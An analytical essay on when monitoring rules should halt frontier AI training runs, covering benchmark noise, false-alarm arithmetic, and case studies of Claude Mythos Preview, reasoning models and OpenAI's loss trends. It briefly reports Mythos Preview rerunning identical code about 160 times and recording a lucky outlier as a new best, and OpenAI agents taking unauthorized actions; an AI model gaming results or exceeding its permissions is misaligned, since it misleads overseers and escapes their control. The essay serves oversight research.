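Many benchmarks now give the model a working computer and ask it to complete a task, so the score depends partly on that computer. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), one Claude model took Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of such tasks, under six different limits on memory and processing power. It scored 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones, partly because crashes fell from 5.8 to 0.5 percent of tasks. With more than three times the recommended resources, the model also solved tasks it had failed under tighter limits, for example by installing large software packages. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

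Repairs to a benchmark can have a larger effect. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. On the corrected version, the scores of 19 AI agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed. Either version therefore works for choosing between agents, but a capability curve that switched versions mid-run might show a false jump of 12 points. Terminal-Bench 4.0, released since then, changes the time and memory limits, repairs more tasks and removes those that had become too easy. A developer can avoid false jumps by keeping one version for the whole run, or by retesting the saved checkpoints whenever the version changes.

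Scores also vary when nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which attempt at each problem they counted. Averaging four independent attempts would halve the standard deviation but take four times as much compute.

To set an alarm level, a developer needs to know how large this noise is for each benchmark. *Signal and Noise* (2025) estimates it from how much scores vary among the last few checkpoints of a single run. Across benchmarks, this variation closely tracked the noise from different starting parameters and from different orderings of the data. A developer could therefore estimate the noise from an earlier run, without training extra models.

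Leaked test questions usually raise a model's score because it has seen the answers, but they lowered the score of Marin's model. Questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level math problems, had leaked into the training data in one format, while the standard test used another. On the standard test, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model Marin compared it with. Its score looked much more reasonable in the leaked format, so a curve that switched formats partway through would have jumped upward.

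During reinforcement learning, the reward can be as misleading as scores on a leaked test. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma also found that the ranking of results changed when an evaluation grew from 36 questions to 500. At a score of 50 percent, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 questions and 2.2 with 500.

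### Six false alarms per run

Suppose a developer removes all these causes and only chance remains. It tests 30 checkpoints on 20 benchmarks each, which makes 600 tests, and sets each test to give a false alarm 1 percent of the time. It should then expect

600 × 0.01 = 6

false alarms in every run. If the tests are independent, the chance of a run with none is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent. Real benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so the six alarms would probably come in clusters and more runs would escape. Even so, a rule that halts on any single alarm would stop most harmless runs.

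The simplest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the run below 5 percent requires a false alarm rate of at most 0.0083 percent per test. A score must then be 3.8 standard errors above its forecast to trigger the alarm, up from 2.3.

The correction makes real jumps easier to miss. If a jump raises a benchmark score by 3 standard errors, the first test after it has a 75 percent chance of triggering the uncorrected alarm, but only a 22 percent chance with the corrected one. Combining the 20 benchmarks into one index reduces the number of tests to 30 and the alarm level to 2.9 standard errors. The index detects gains well when they occur on most of the benchmarks, but not when they occur on just one.

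### What an alarm means when real jumps are rare

Suppose the developer has reduced the false-alarm rate to 5 percent per run, the rule catches 90 percent of real jumps, and one run in 50 has a real jump. In 1,000 runs, 20 would have a real jump, and the rule would catch 18 of them. Of the other 980 runs, 49 would give a false alarm. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27 percent, would be real.

The one-in-50 figure is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

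| Runs with a real jump | Real jumps detected | Other runs with a false alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| 1 in 50 | 99% | 5% | 29% |
| 1 in 50 | 90% | 1% | 65% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 1 in 500 | 90% | 5% | 3% |

Catching more real jumps would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because the rule already catches most of them. Reducing false alarms would raise it far more. Without the correction for 600 tests, nearly every run would trigger an alarm, and only about 2 percent of those runs would contain a real jump, roughly the same share as among all runs.

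With nearly three false alarms for every real one, staff will come to expect that the next alarm is false too. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to effective testing. A team dismisses an early warning as a false positive, often because of a tight deadline, and then works to justify the dismissal.

### When a stop is worth its cost

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a stop if the danger is great enough. Let p be the probability that continuing the run is really dangerous, C the cost of a needless stop, and L the loss from failing to stop a dangerous run. Each choice can go wrong in one way:

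- Stopping wastes C if the run was safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C.
- Continuing loses L if the run was dangerous, so its expected cost is pL.

Stopping is better when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C/(C + L)

If L is 99 times C, the developer should stop whenever p is above 1 percent. If L and C are equal, the developer should stop only when p is above 50 percent.

Most real jumps are probably harmless, so p is lower than the share of alarms that are real. If one real jump in ten is dangerous, an alarm in the one-in-50 example raises p to 2.7 percent, and stopping is worthwhile if L is more than about 36 times C. If the run finishes without an alarm, p is about 0.02 percent rather than zero, because the rule misses a few jumps. Continuing was then the right choice unless L is more than about 4,700 times C.

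If the ratio is between 36 and 4,700, the developer should stop the run when the alarm sounds and continue when it doesn't. Below 36, the developer should ignore the alarm. Above 4,700, the run is too dangerous to continue even without an alarm, so it needs a better test or shouldn't start. People who disagree about automatic stops may accept the same error rates and disagree only about L.

The formula assumes that a stop prevents the whole loss. If a stop prevents only half of it, for example because a rival soon trains a similar model, L/2 replaces L and the developer needs stronger evidence to stop. C also varies, mainly with the length of the halt.

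### Requiring agreement between tests

Suppose the rule requires two tests to agree, and each test catches 90 percent of real jumps and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of other runs. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm in only 0.25 percent of those other runs, and 87 percent of joint alarms are real. However, the rule catches only 81 percent of real jumps, and it will miss a jump in an ability that only one of the tests measures.

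The two tests are hard to make independent, since a lower learning rate or better data can raise both scores. If half of each test's false alarms come from a cause that affects both, the joint false-alarm rate is about 2.5 percent and only 40 percent of joint alarms are real. Even independently written programs tend to fail together, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in a 1986 experiment cited by Tran and Dang (2026) in *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack*.

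Two tests therefore work best as a pair when different faults affect them. Marin's shuffling problem changed the training loss but not the held-out loss. Two programming benchmarks run on the same servers would be a much weaker pair, because a change in memory limits could raise both scores.

### Requiring several readings in a row

Tran and Dang built a monitor with a rule of this kind. They trained a copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with their own training software and compared it with a run on standard software. Every few minutes the monitor reads the latest held-out loss. If the loss is more than 5 percent higher than the standard run's at the same step for three evaluations in a row, the monitor stops the run and leaves a marker on disk so that the program that restarts crashed runs doesn't restart this one.

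The standard run covered only the first 2,000 of 18,865 steps. Tran and Dang estimated its loss for the remaining steps by drawing a curve to the published final loss. They let the monitor use this estimate to issue warnings but not to stop training, because a wrongly drawn curve could end a healthy run that had taken days. After step 2,000, the monitor could stop training only if the loss went too long without improving on its best value. The same distinction between warning and stopping would suit a capability stop, whose baseline is usually an extrapolation.

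This monitor guards against failed runs. A model that learned abnormally fast would pass every check, because its loss would be below the reference. The monitor's record is also short. In a second run, which trained a small model on medical questions, it issued 146 verdicts without an alert, but it checked every minute and the run had only 14 evaluations.

Tran and Dang's data show how the opposite rule, which stops a run for learning too fast, might behave. Their GPT-2 run had a lower loss than the standard run at all eight shared evaluations. A rule that stops a run after three consecutive readings at least 1 percent below the standard run would have stopped this harmless run at step 1,000. A 5 percent margin would not have stopped it, since the largest gap was 2.3 percent. But 5 percent would be far too loose for frontier runs. On a loss of 0.8, it is 0.04, or nearly two years of OpenAI's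 progress at the pace before 2026.

The cause of that gap is unclear. Tran and Dang think it came mostly from their slightly larger training batches. But by step 750, the larger batches had added only about one and a half steps' worth of data, enough to lower the loss by roughly 0.003. The gap was 0.108, so some other difference between the two programs probably caused most of it. A baseline from an earlier run may therefore be unreliable if the developer has since changed its software, even if the recipe is nearly the same.

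Requiring several high readings in a row is a good way to filter out brief noise. If each reading has an independent 5 percent chance of being falsely high, three in a row will all be high about once in 8,000 cases. If a falsely high reading gives the next one a 50 percent chance of being high too, the figure is once in 80. Requiring more readings doesn't help when the cause is lasting, such as a change of data. The run also continues while the readings are collected. With tests at every 25 percent increase in compute, a jump just after one test won't produce its third high reading until the run's compute has nearly doubled. A CUSUM avoids part of this delay for large jumps, because one very high score can count for as much as several moderately high ones.

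### Holding a run before stopping it

A first alarm can trigger a short hold instead of a long stop. Suppose a long stop causes a loss of 100 units, a hold of a few hours causes a loss of 1, and a missed danger causes a loss of 2,000. Under the formula, a hold is justified when p is above 0.05 percent and a long stop when p is above 4.8 percent. An alarm that raises p to 2.7 percent, as in the earlier example, therefore justifies a hold but not a long stop. If an independent retest during the hold also gives an alarm, p rises to 8.7 percent, which justifies the long stop.

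The causes a retest can rule out depend on its design. Testing the same checkpoint on new questions will show whether the score came from luck or a leaked question, but not whether it came from a lower learning rate. To handle hardware faults, Altenbernd and colleagues recompute the latest training step whenever their detector flags a suspicious update, which worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. After a capability alarm, a developer could repeat a longer stretch of training on other machines, starting from the checkpoint before the jump. If the jump disappears, a hardware fault is a likely explanation. If checkpoints are saved every 2 percent of the run, the repeat takes 2 percent of the run's compute.

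Slowing the run by testing the model after each short stretch of training wastes less time than a hold. But the model keeps learning while people investigate, so slowing makes sense only when one more stretch is unlikely to be dangerous.

All these remedies make the rule slower or less sensitive, and so increase the number of missed alarms.

### Growth that never breaks the curve

A model can become dangerous through steady progress, which a test for breaks won't detect. Progress can even accelerate without triggering the alarm if the rule keeps updating its baseline. Suppose each gain is 10 percent larger than the last, and the rule compares the latest three gains with the three before. The slope ratio is always 1.1³, or about 1.33, so it never reaches a cutoff of 1.5. After ten more tests, the model is improving 2.6 times as fast as at the start. A fixed baseline from early in the run would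 reveal this acceleration, but it would also cause more false alarms when progress changes for ordinary reasons.

### Scores that lag behind learning

A high learning rate hides some of what a checkpoint has learned. Cooling a copy (lowering its learning rate before the test) can reveal it, but may take too much compute. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, the team could do this regularly for its 7-billion-parameter model but not for the 32-billion-parameter one. For the larger model, it averaged the parameters of four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart and tested the averaged model.

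Averaging smooths out the unsettled parameters, but it mixes the newest checkpoint with older ones. The four checkpoints are on average 1,500 steps older than the newest. If a new ability depends on recent changes to the parameters, the average may not show it at full strength. A frontier developer that finds regular cooled copies take too much compute would have to choose between a noisy score from the newest checkpoint and an averaged score that may show a new ability late.

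### Tests that can no longer respond

A test stops being useful for detecting jumps well before the model gets every question right. On a test with 89 tasks, the number in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a score of 95 percent has a standard error of 2.3 points. A perfect score would be only 2.2 standard errors higher, so no improvement could trigger an alarm set at three standard errors. The developer has to replace the test before the model scores that high, and run the old and new tests together for several checkpoints to give the new one a baseline.

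A model may also score below its real ability, in which case a harder test does not help by itself.

### The chance of missing a threshold

Bova and colleagues offer a formal model of missed alarms. It places danger on a single scale and gives the tests a detection rate, r, at each level. Tests for levels that the AI system hasn't reached always come back negative, and the estimate of danger is the highest level at which any test comes back positive. If the system's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

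P(missed) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

If the rate is a constant k, the chance of missing the system is exp(−k(y − y*)). A system that has just crossed the threshold will probably go undetected, and the chance of missing it falls as it passes through more levels that the tests cover well.

The paper compares two sets of tests on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. The stronger set has four times the detection rate of the weaker one. When the tests detect the crossing, the stronger set does so an average of 0.5 steps past the threshold, and the weaker set 1.5 steps past it. The table uses detection rates of 2 and 0.5, which reproduce the published results, to give the chance that the crossing is still undetected at level 10.

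| Coverage of the scale | Threshold | Missed by strong tests | Missed by weak tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate at every level | 5 | Under 0.01% | 8% |
| Rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 5 | 9% | 41% |
| Rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 8 | 82% | 82% |

In the last row, the strong tests have no advantage because all their strength is below the threshold. If nobody tests for an ability, the rate is zero and the chance of missing it is 100 percent. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the system's current level and tests for more severe dangers. Testing only near the current level leaves the estimate further behind as systems improve, while testing only at the threshold gives no warning that a system is approaching it.

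The model assumes that tests never give false positives, so it cannot show how many false alarms a developer would have to accept for better detection. It also reduces danger to one dimension, although a system may be far more advanced in one dangerous skill than in another.

The same model shows how a gap in testing can create a false jump. In one of the paper's cases, the detection rate is 0.1 up to level 6 and 2 above it. As the true level rises steadily from 5 to 6, 7 and 8, the average estimate goes from 1.1 to 1.5, 6.0 and 7.4. A stop rule would probably trigger at level 7, two levels after the system crossed the threshold, and investigators would look for a sudden change that never happened.

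## Three recent trend breaks and what a stop rule would have done

Capability trends across finished AI models have broken upward three times since 2024. Scores began to rise faster when reasoning models arrived, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the company's earlier trend, and the loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall steeply in 2026. The companies have published almost no checkpoint scores from these runs, so we have to infer some of what a stop rule would have detected during each one.

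### The arrival of reasoning models

A reasoning model learns, mainly through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI released its first, o1, in late 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: its capability index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. On all but the WeirdML V2 index, two straight lines gave the best forecasts, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so the break was both a jump and a kink.

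Companies also released models more often in this period, which can make progress look faster on a graph. Epoch AI so prepared its data in four ways, one of which filled in daily values between record-setting models, and the speed-up appeared in all four. It also dropped single models or blocks of days to see whether another curve would fit better. Several curves that bend gradually upward fit almost as well as the two lines. The evidence for a speed-up is good, but the data can't establish its exact size or show that it began on a particular date.

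The cause is harder to isolate because several things changed within a few months. Companies spent more on reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and let them use more computation for each answer. The three records that sped up also rely heavily on programming and mathematics tasks, where software can check the answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, so models may have improved less at work that is harder to grade. The lack of a bend on WeirdML V2 fits this explanation, although its short history could also be the reason.

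Part of the speed-up may have been temporary. Reinforcement learning began with little compute, which companies could multiply many times in a year or two. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, that amount can grow only as fast as a company's total compute, and progress could slow again.

METR's time horizons show how long it took to tell a faster trend from noise. The table uses the task lengths Lee reports. The last column gives the doubling time between each model and the one in the row above.

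| Model | Release | Task length completed half the time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Extending that trend from GPT-4 gives o1 a time horizon of 32 minutes, close to its actual 40, so a stop rule based on time horizons would not have triggered for o1. METR's original report did suggest that the doubling time had fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but that estimate rested on only six models, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on a later update. The update put the doubling time at about 3.5 months, a slope ratio of 2 to the original trend on a logarithmic scale.

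Even then, the newest point added little certainty, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A true figure of 5 hours would put the doubling time since GPT-5 at about eight months, slower than the original trend, while 66 hours would put it at about six weeks. Lee concluded in April 2026 that the acceleration of the preceding months could be real or a statistical artefact.

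### What a stop rule would have done with o1

A capability index would have flagged o1 much sooner than time horizons did. On Anthropic's version of the index, o1 scores 142.5, 9.6 points above Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the best score rose by 5 to 7 points a year before reasoning models and by about 14 a year afterwards. The two organisations' scales differ somewhat, but o1's lead equalled roughly one and a half to two years of progress at the older pace.

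Monitoring the loss would not have warned of the gain, since o1 has the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. A rule that tested checkpoints during reinforcement learning could have detected it, but only with a suitable horizontal axis. If reinforcement learning added 5 percent to the run's compute, it would cover only 0.07 of a doubling on an axis marked in doublings of compute. Even a slow, steady improvement would then look like a vertical jump, and the rule would stop the training of every reasoning model. Plotting scores against reinforcement learning steps avoids this problem, but OpenAI had no earlier run of the same kind from which to estimate a normal slope.

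A rule that compared o1's checkpoints with the best existing model would have had a good chance of triggering, and a hold of a few days would have been the right response. OpenAI was using a new method that had suddenly made its models much better at mathematics and code, and nobody yet knew which other abilities it would bring out. A long stop looks wrong in hindsight, since o1 caused no known catastrophe. A rule based on a change in the pace of progress could not have settled whether to stop in 2024, because detecting the change required scores from several more reasoning models that developers had not finished training.

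### Mythos Preview and its slope ratio

Anthropic began tracking a slope ratio because its earlier tests could no longer rule out that a model would greatly speed up AI research. It used to give each model a set of AI research tasks, and a model that failed them was unlikely to speed up research much. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the model beat the best human performance on all of them, as its immediate predecessors had. The company turned to its capability index, reasoning that if progress had not sped up, AI could not be speeding it up much. This is sensible, but a slowdown elsewhere, for example in the growth of training compute, could hide a speed-up caused by AI.

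Anthropic fitted two lines to the scores of its own record-setting models and tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. The second line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on the breakpoint. Much of that range comes from having so few models. With the latest breakpoint, the second slope depends mainly on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which came out two months apart.

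The ratio of the new pace to the old depends heavily on release dates. Anthropic later estimated the old trend at about 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of schedule. Two months of normal progress would have added 2.3 points, so Mythos Preview was about 8 points better than Opus 4.6, assuming Opus 4.6 was on the trend line. A gain of 8 points in two months is 48 a year, or 3.5 times the old pace. If Anthropic had released the same model two months later, the ratio would have been 1.8. Release dates don't affect a capability curve plotted against compute within a single training run.

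Anthropic checked the result by replaying the index release by release, removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and refitting the index 100 times on random subsets containing 80 percent of the benchmarks. The error bars on Mythos Preview were still large, because most benchmarks were too easy for it. The system card describes these checks inconsistently. It calls the slope ratio relatively stable in one passage, but concludes that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. The bend was probably real, but the evidence was too weak to show whether the pace had doubled or quadrupled.

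### Anthropic's case that AI had not doubled the pace

The cause of the bend mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", meaning roughly two years of AI progress in one year for reasons related to automating research. The company fears a loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds it up further. In April it gave four reasons why the bend did not show such a doubling in the pace of progress.

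- Human researchers had made the advances behind the gain. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models then available had given no significant help.
- The slope looks backward. It reflects the work that produced Mythos Preview, whereas the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview would do for later models.
- Faster staff don't speed up progress by the same factor. Technical staff put their productivity with Mythos Preview at about four times what it would be without AI, but research also needs compute for experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress this way would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.
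- Early reports of major discoveries by the model had shrunk on inspection. In some cases it had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

The interviews are the most direct evidence of the four and the hardest to check. Anthropic said it could not reveal the advances publicly, though it gave outside reviewers more detail. The argument about backward-looking slopes is sound, but it means a slope ratio will detect AI-driven acceleration only after AI has helped build a better model.

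The productivity argument depends on an estimate that outsiders can't check either. A simple way to model it is

speed-up in progress = (productivity gain)^e

where e is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far progress depends on researchers' work instead of on compute. Anthropic's figures, with a fortyfold gain needed for a doubling, imply that e is about 0.19. The table compares that with a value of 0.4, chosen for illustration.

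| Value of e | Progress if staff are 4 times as productive | Progress if staff are 12 times as productive | Productivity gain needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3× | 1.6× | About 40× |
| 0.4 | 1.7× | 2.7× | 5.7× |

Users of Anthropic's best internal model were reporting a twelvefold gain by October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Taken at face value, that gain would put the company well past a doubling if e is 0.4 but short of one if e is 0.19.

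There are good reasons not to take such reports at face value. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI is very unlikely to help Anthropic as much as having every employee do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. It expects that AI progress would be much faster if this were true. A METR note by Thomas Kwa estimates productivity from code output instead of opinions. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, which under standard economic assumptions implies that coding agents alone more than double an individual researcher's productivity.

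Anthropic relied most heavily on a qualitative judgment that Mythos Preview, which its staff used every day, did not seem close to replacing them, particularly the senior ones. In one case the model reran identical code about 160 times in the hope of a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. But in an outside test, it rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Testers estimated that the work would take an experienced engineer several days to a week.

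In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR considered the staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample and its framing. It also argued that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

### A single step or a faster trend

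In April, Mythos Preview could have been a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days later, scored only about 1 point above the old line. This was weak evidence against a lasting change, because Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview and so did not extend the company's frontier, and because nine days left little time for Mythos Preview to have helped build it. The later Claude Opus 5 was on the higher line.

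Estimates of the speed-up converged on a doubling as more models came out. The thezvi blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 times from the Haiku 5.5 system card. The best public estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and found that its index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

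Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes unreleased models. Including them makes a faster trend much more plausible than a single jump. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped at Mythos Preview and then continued at its old rate.

METR's overall judgment was more cautious than its statistics, and it thought the true speed-up on well-specified tasks could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline raises the ratio even if later progress is ordinary. But METR's baseline, which runs from March 2024 to October 2025, also covers the arrival of reasoning models. If Anthropic benefited from that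 earlier acceleration, as its rivals did, the new acceleration was in addition to it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects more broadly to benchmark trends. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than benchmark extrapolations predict. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly than predicted. This is a good reason not to treat a doubling of index growth as a doubling of usefulness. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, so the argument doesn't refute METR's finding about that company's scores.

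### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR also considered a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the speed-up, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. This only partly supports the account the company gave in April, because METR also thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

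The 80 percent estimate puts Anthropic close to the threshold. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.18, so AI multiplied it by about 1.6. If the threshold requires AI to double the pace on its own, Anthropic had not reached it. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the policy's wording is less demanding. It requires that progress double, that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seem likely to lead to further acceleration. On that reading, 1.9 is just short of the threshold, and METR's interval extends well past it.

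The positions of Anthropic and METR changed as follows during 2026:

| Date | Source | Speed-up | Had Anthropic met the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic, on Mythos Preview | 1.86 to 4.3, not attributed to AI | No, but with less confidence than for any earlier model |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Less than 2 | No |
| 5 November | METR, on the private version of that report | 1.97 | Plausibly by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers leaned towards no |
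| 5 November | METR, on data up to October | 1.9 | Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on Mythos 5.2 | None given | Not because of this model, though the company was uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's filing for its stock offering | None given | Yes |

Zinner points out that the filing and the system card from the day before can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. The card assesses one model, while the filing rests on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The policy allows this because a company can meet the threshold if it will "observe or expect" a doubling. Anthropic also acknowledged in its filings that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

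Anthropic and its critics now agree that it has met the threshold, but outsiders can't properly check the reasons. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and Zinner notes that the redactions also covered forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the risk. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment about the most important part of the evidence.

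### Whether a rule should have stopped Mythos Preview

A slope ratio across models would have come too late to stop the runs that mattered. METR dates the acceleration from October 2025. The first published sign was Anthropic's slope ratio six months later, and METR's interval came seven months after that. By then Anthropic had finished training three more internal models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, according to The Indian Express. The same kind of test was much faster in Ho and colleagues' simulations, but Anthropic had few record-setting models, and the benchmarks were too easy to score the most important one precisely.

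A stop rule applied during the Mythos Preview run might have worked much sooner. Anthropic writes that early indications during training suggested very strong general capabilities. It does not explain what those indications were, so the scores may have jumped, bent or climbed smoothly past those of Opus 4.6. A rule that triggered only on breaks would have missed a smooth climb. A rule that compared each checkpoint with the best existing model could have triggered if the lead it required was less than about 8 points.

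Anthropic responded with something close to a hold. For the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, and Anthropic released an early version internally on 24 February. Anthropic found problems with its safety processes after staff began using the model, so 24 hours was probably too short.

The danger turned out to be in cybersecurity. In a test without some of the Firefox browser's normal defences, Opus 4.6 exploited flaws in the browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably. Mythos Preview could also find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems without human help. Anthropic restricted the model to selected partners, who used it to secure their software.

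None of this was visible in the index. A model that had gained 5.8 points by getting better at chemistry questions and long documents would have produced the same bend but been much less dangerous. Someone had to run hacking tests to find out which abilities had improved. Knowing the cause of the bend would not have shown how dangerous the model was either, since a model that can break into operating systems is dangerous whether people or AI devised the training method.

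A hold on Mythos Preview would therefore have been right, and the information available during training justified it. The case for a long stop was weaker, because restricting access dealt with much of the danger of misuse and the partners gained a useful tool for defence. If the stop was meant to prevent AI-driven acceleration, outsiders could not have decided in April whether to support it, because that depended on interviews Anthropic could not publish.

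### The fall in OpenAI's loss

Cotra and Denain calculated that since early 2026 the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen by roughly 0.15 a year, about seven times the pace of 2022 through 2025. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new pace, compared with nearly three years at the old one. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, since each reduction in loss normally takes more compute than the last.

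In a footnote to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and in smaller part to automation, although AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. His explanation of the acceleration is plausible, but OpenAI has not published a breakdown of the causes, so it is no easier to check than Anthropic's.

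The slope ratio of seven depends heavily on the baseline. Most of the fall in loss from 2022 through 2025 came between GPT-3.5 (0.99) and GPT-4 (0.91), and the curve was nearly flat after that. If the baseline ran from GPT-4 to o3, which had a loss of 0.902 two years later, the old pace would be only about 0.004 a year and the ratio would be nearly 40. Because OpenAI gives GPT-4's loss only as "about 0.91", rounding alone could put the ratio anywhere from 25 to more than 100. A slope ratio is therefore a poor trigger when the old curve is almost flat, and a rule that set a minimum fall in loss would be more stable.

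The flat stretch may also reflect OpenAI's choices about which models to train. GPT-4.5, a larger model, reached 0.876 in the middle of it. OpenAI could evidently lower the loss by training a larger model, but it mostly put its effort into reasoning. Some of the drop in 2026 may therefore be catch-up, as may also be true for Anthropic.

Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, which could have several possible causes. One is the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It came too early to have produced a sudden fall in 2026, but it could have made the earlier years look flatter. If each new token holds 3 percent more text, the loss per token rises by about 0.027 with no change in the model. Correcting for that would increase the earlier decline from about 0.09 to 0.115 and reduce the ratio from seven to a little over five.

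The small held-out sample is a more serious problem because it could affect the recent points. If recent models trained on more code that resembled the sample, or on leaked copies of it, their loss on it would fall faster than their general ability improved. But leaked code would not explain the burst of mathematical results from the model at 0.76. A real improvement probably caused most of the fall, though the sample may exaggerate it.

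### What a loss rule would have done

A test for jumps within each run could easily have gone all of 2026 without triggering. A better training recipe tends to make the loss fall faster from early on, so every run can follow a smooth curve while each new curve lies well below the last. A stop rule has to compare each run with earlier ones to detect this.

thezvi reports that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, or 0.876. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman places the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol in the same range as Microsoft's own model, at 0.819. If those comparisons are roughly right, the loss fell by more than 6 percent from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, about two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Even a rule with a 5 percent margin, which seemed far too loose for frontier runs, would then have stopped the newer run before pretraining ended.

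In hindsight, a hold at that point had a good chance of being useful. OpenAI associates losses below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity, and it paused some training that summer after its agents took unauthorized actions. However, no public evidence shows that the lower loss caused those actions, and OpenAI could not have known from the loss to look for them. Testers would have needed to examine the checkpoint's abilities and the behaviour of agents built on it.

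At the time, the loss alone would not have justified a long stop. OpenAI still had its older models, so it could have settled much of the uncertainty during a short stop by testing the older models and the new one on a second set of unseen text and converting the results to bits per byte. If the new model had kept its lead, the change of tokenizer and a leak of the original code would both have been unlikely explanations, and OpenAI could have moved on to testing the model's capabilities.

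## Forecasting an overshoot from early tests

The second half of Hillebrandt's trigger stops training if early tests suggest that the finished model will be far past the frontier, even if the curve never breaks. The developer therefore has to forecast the result of a large run from its first part or from much smaller runs.

### A comparison at 10^19 FLOP

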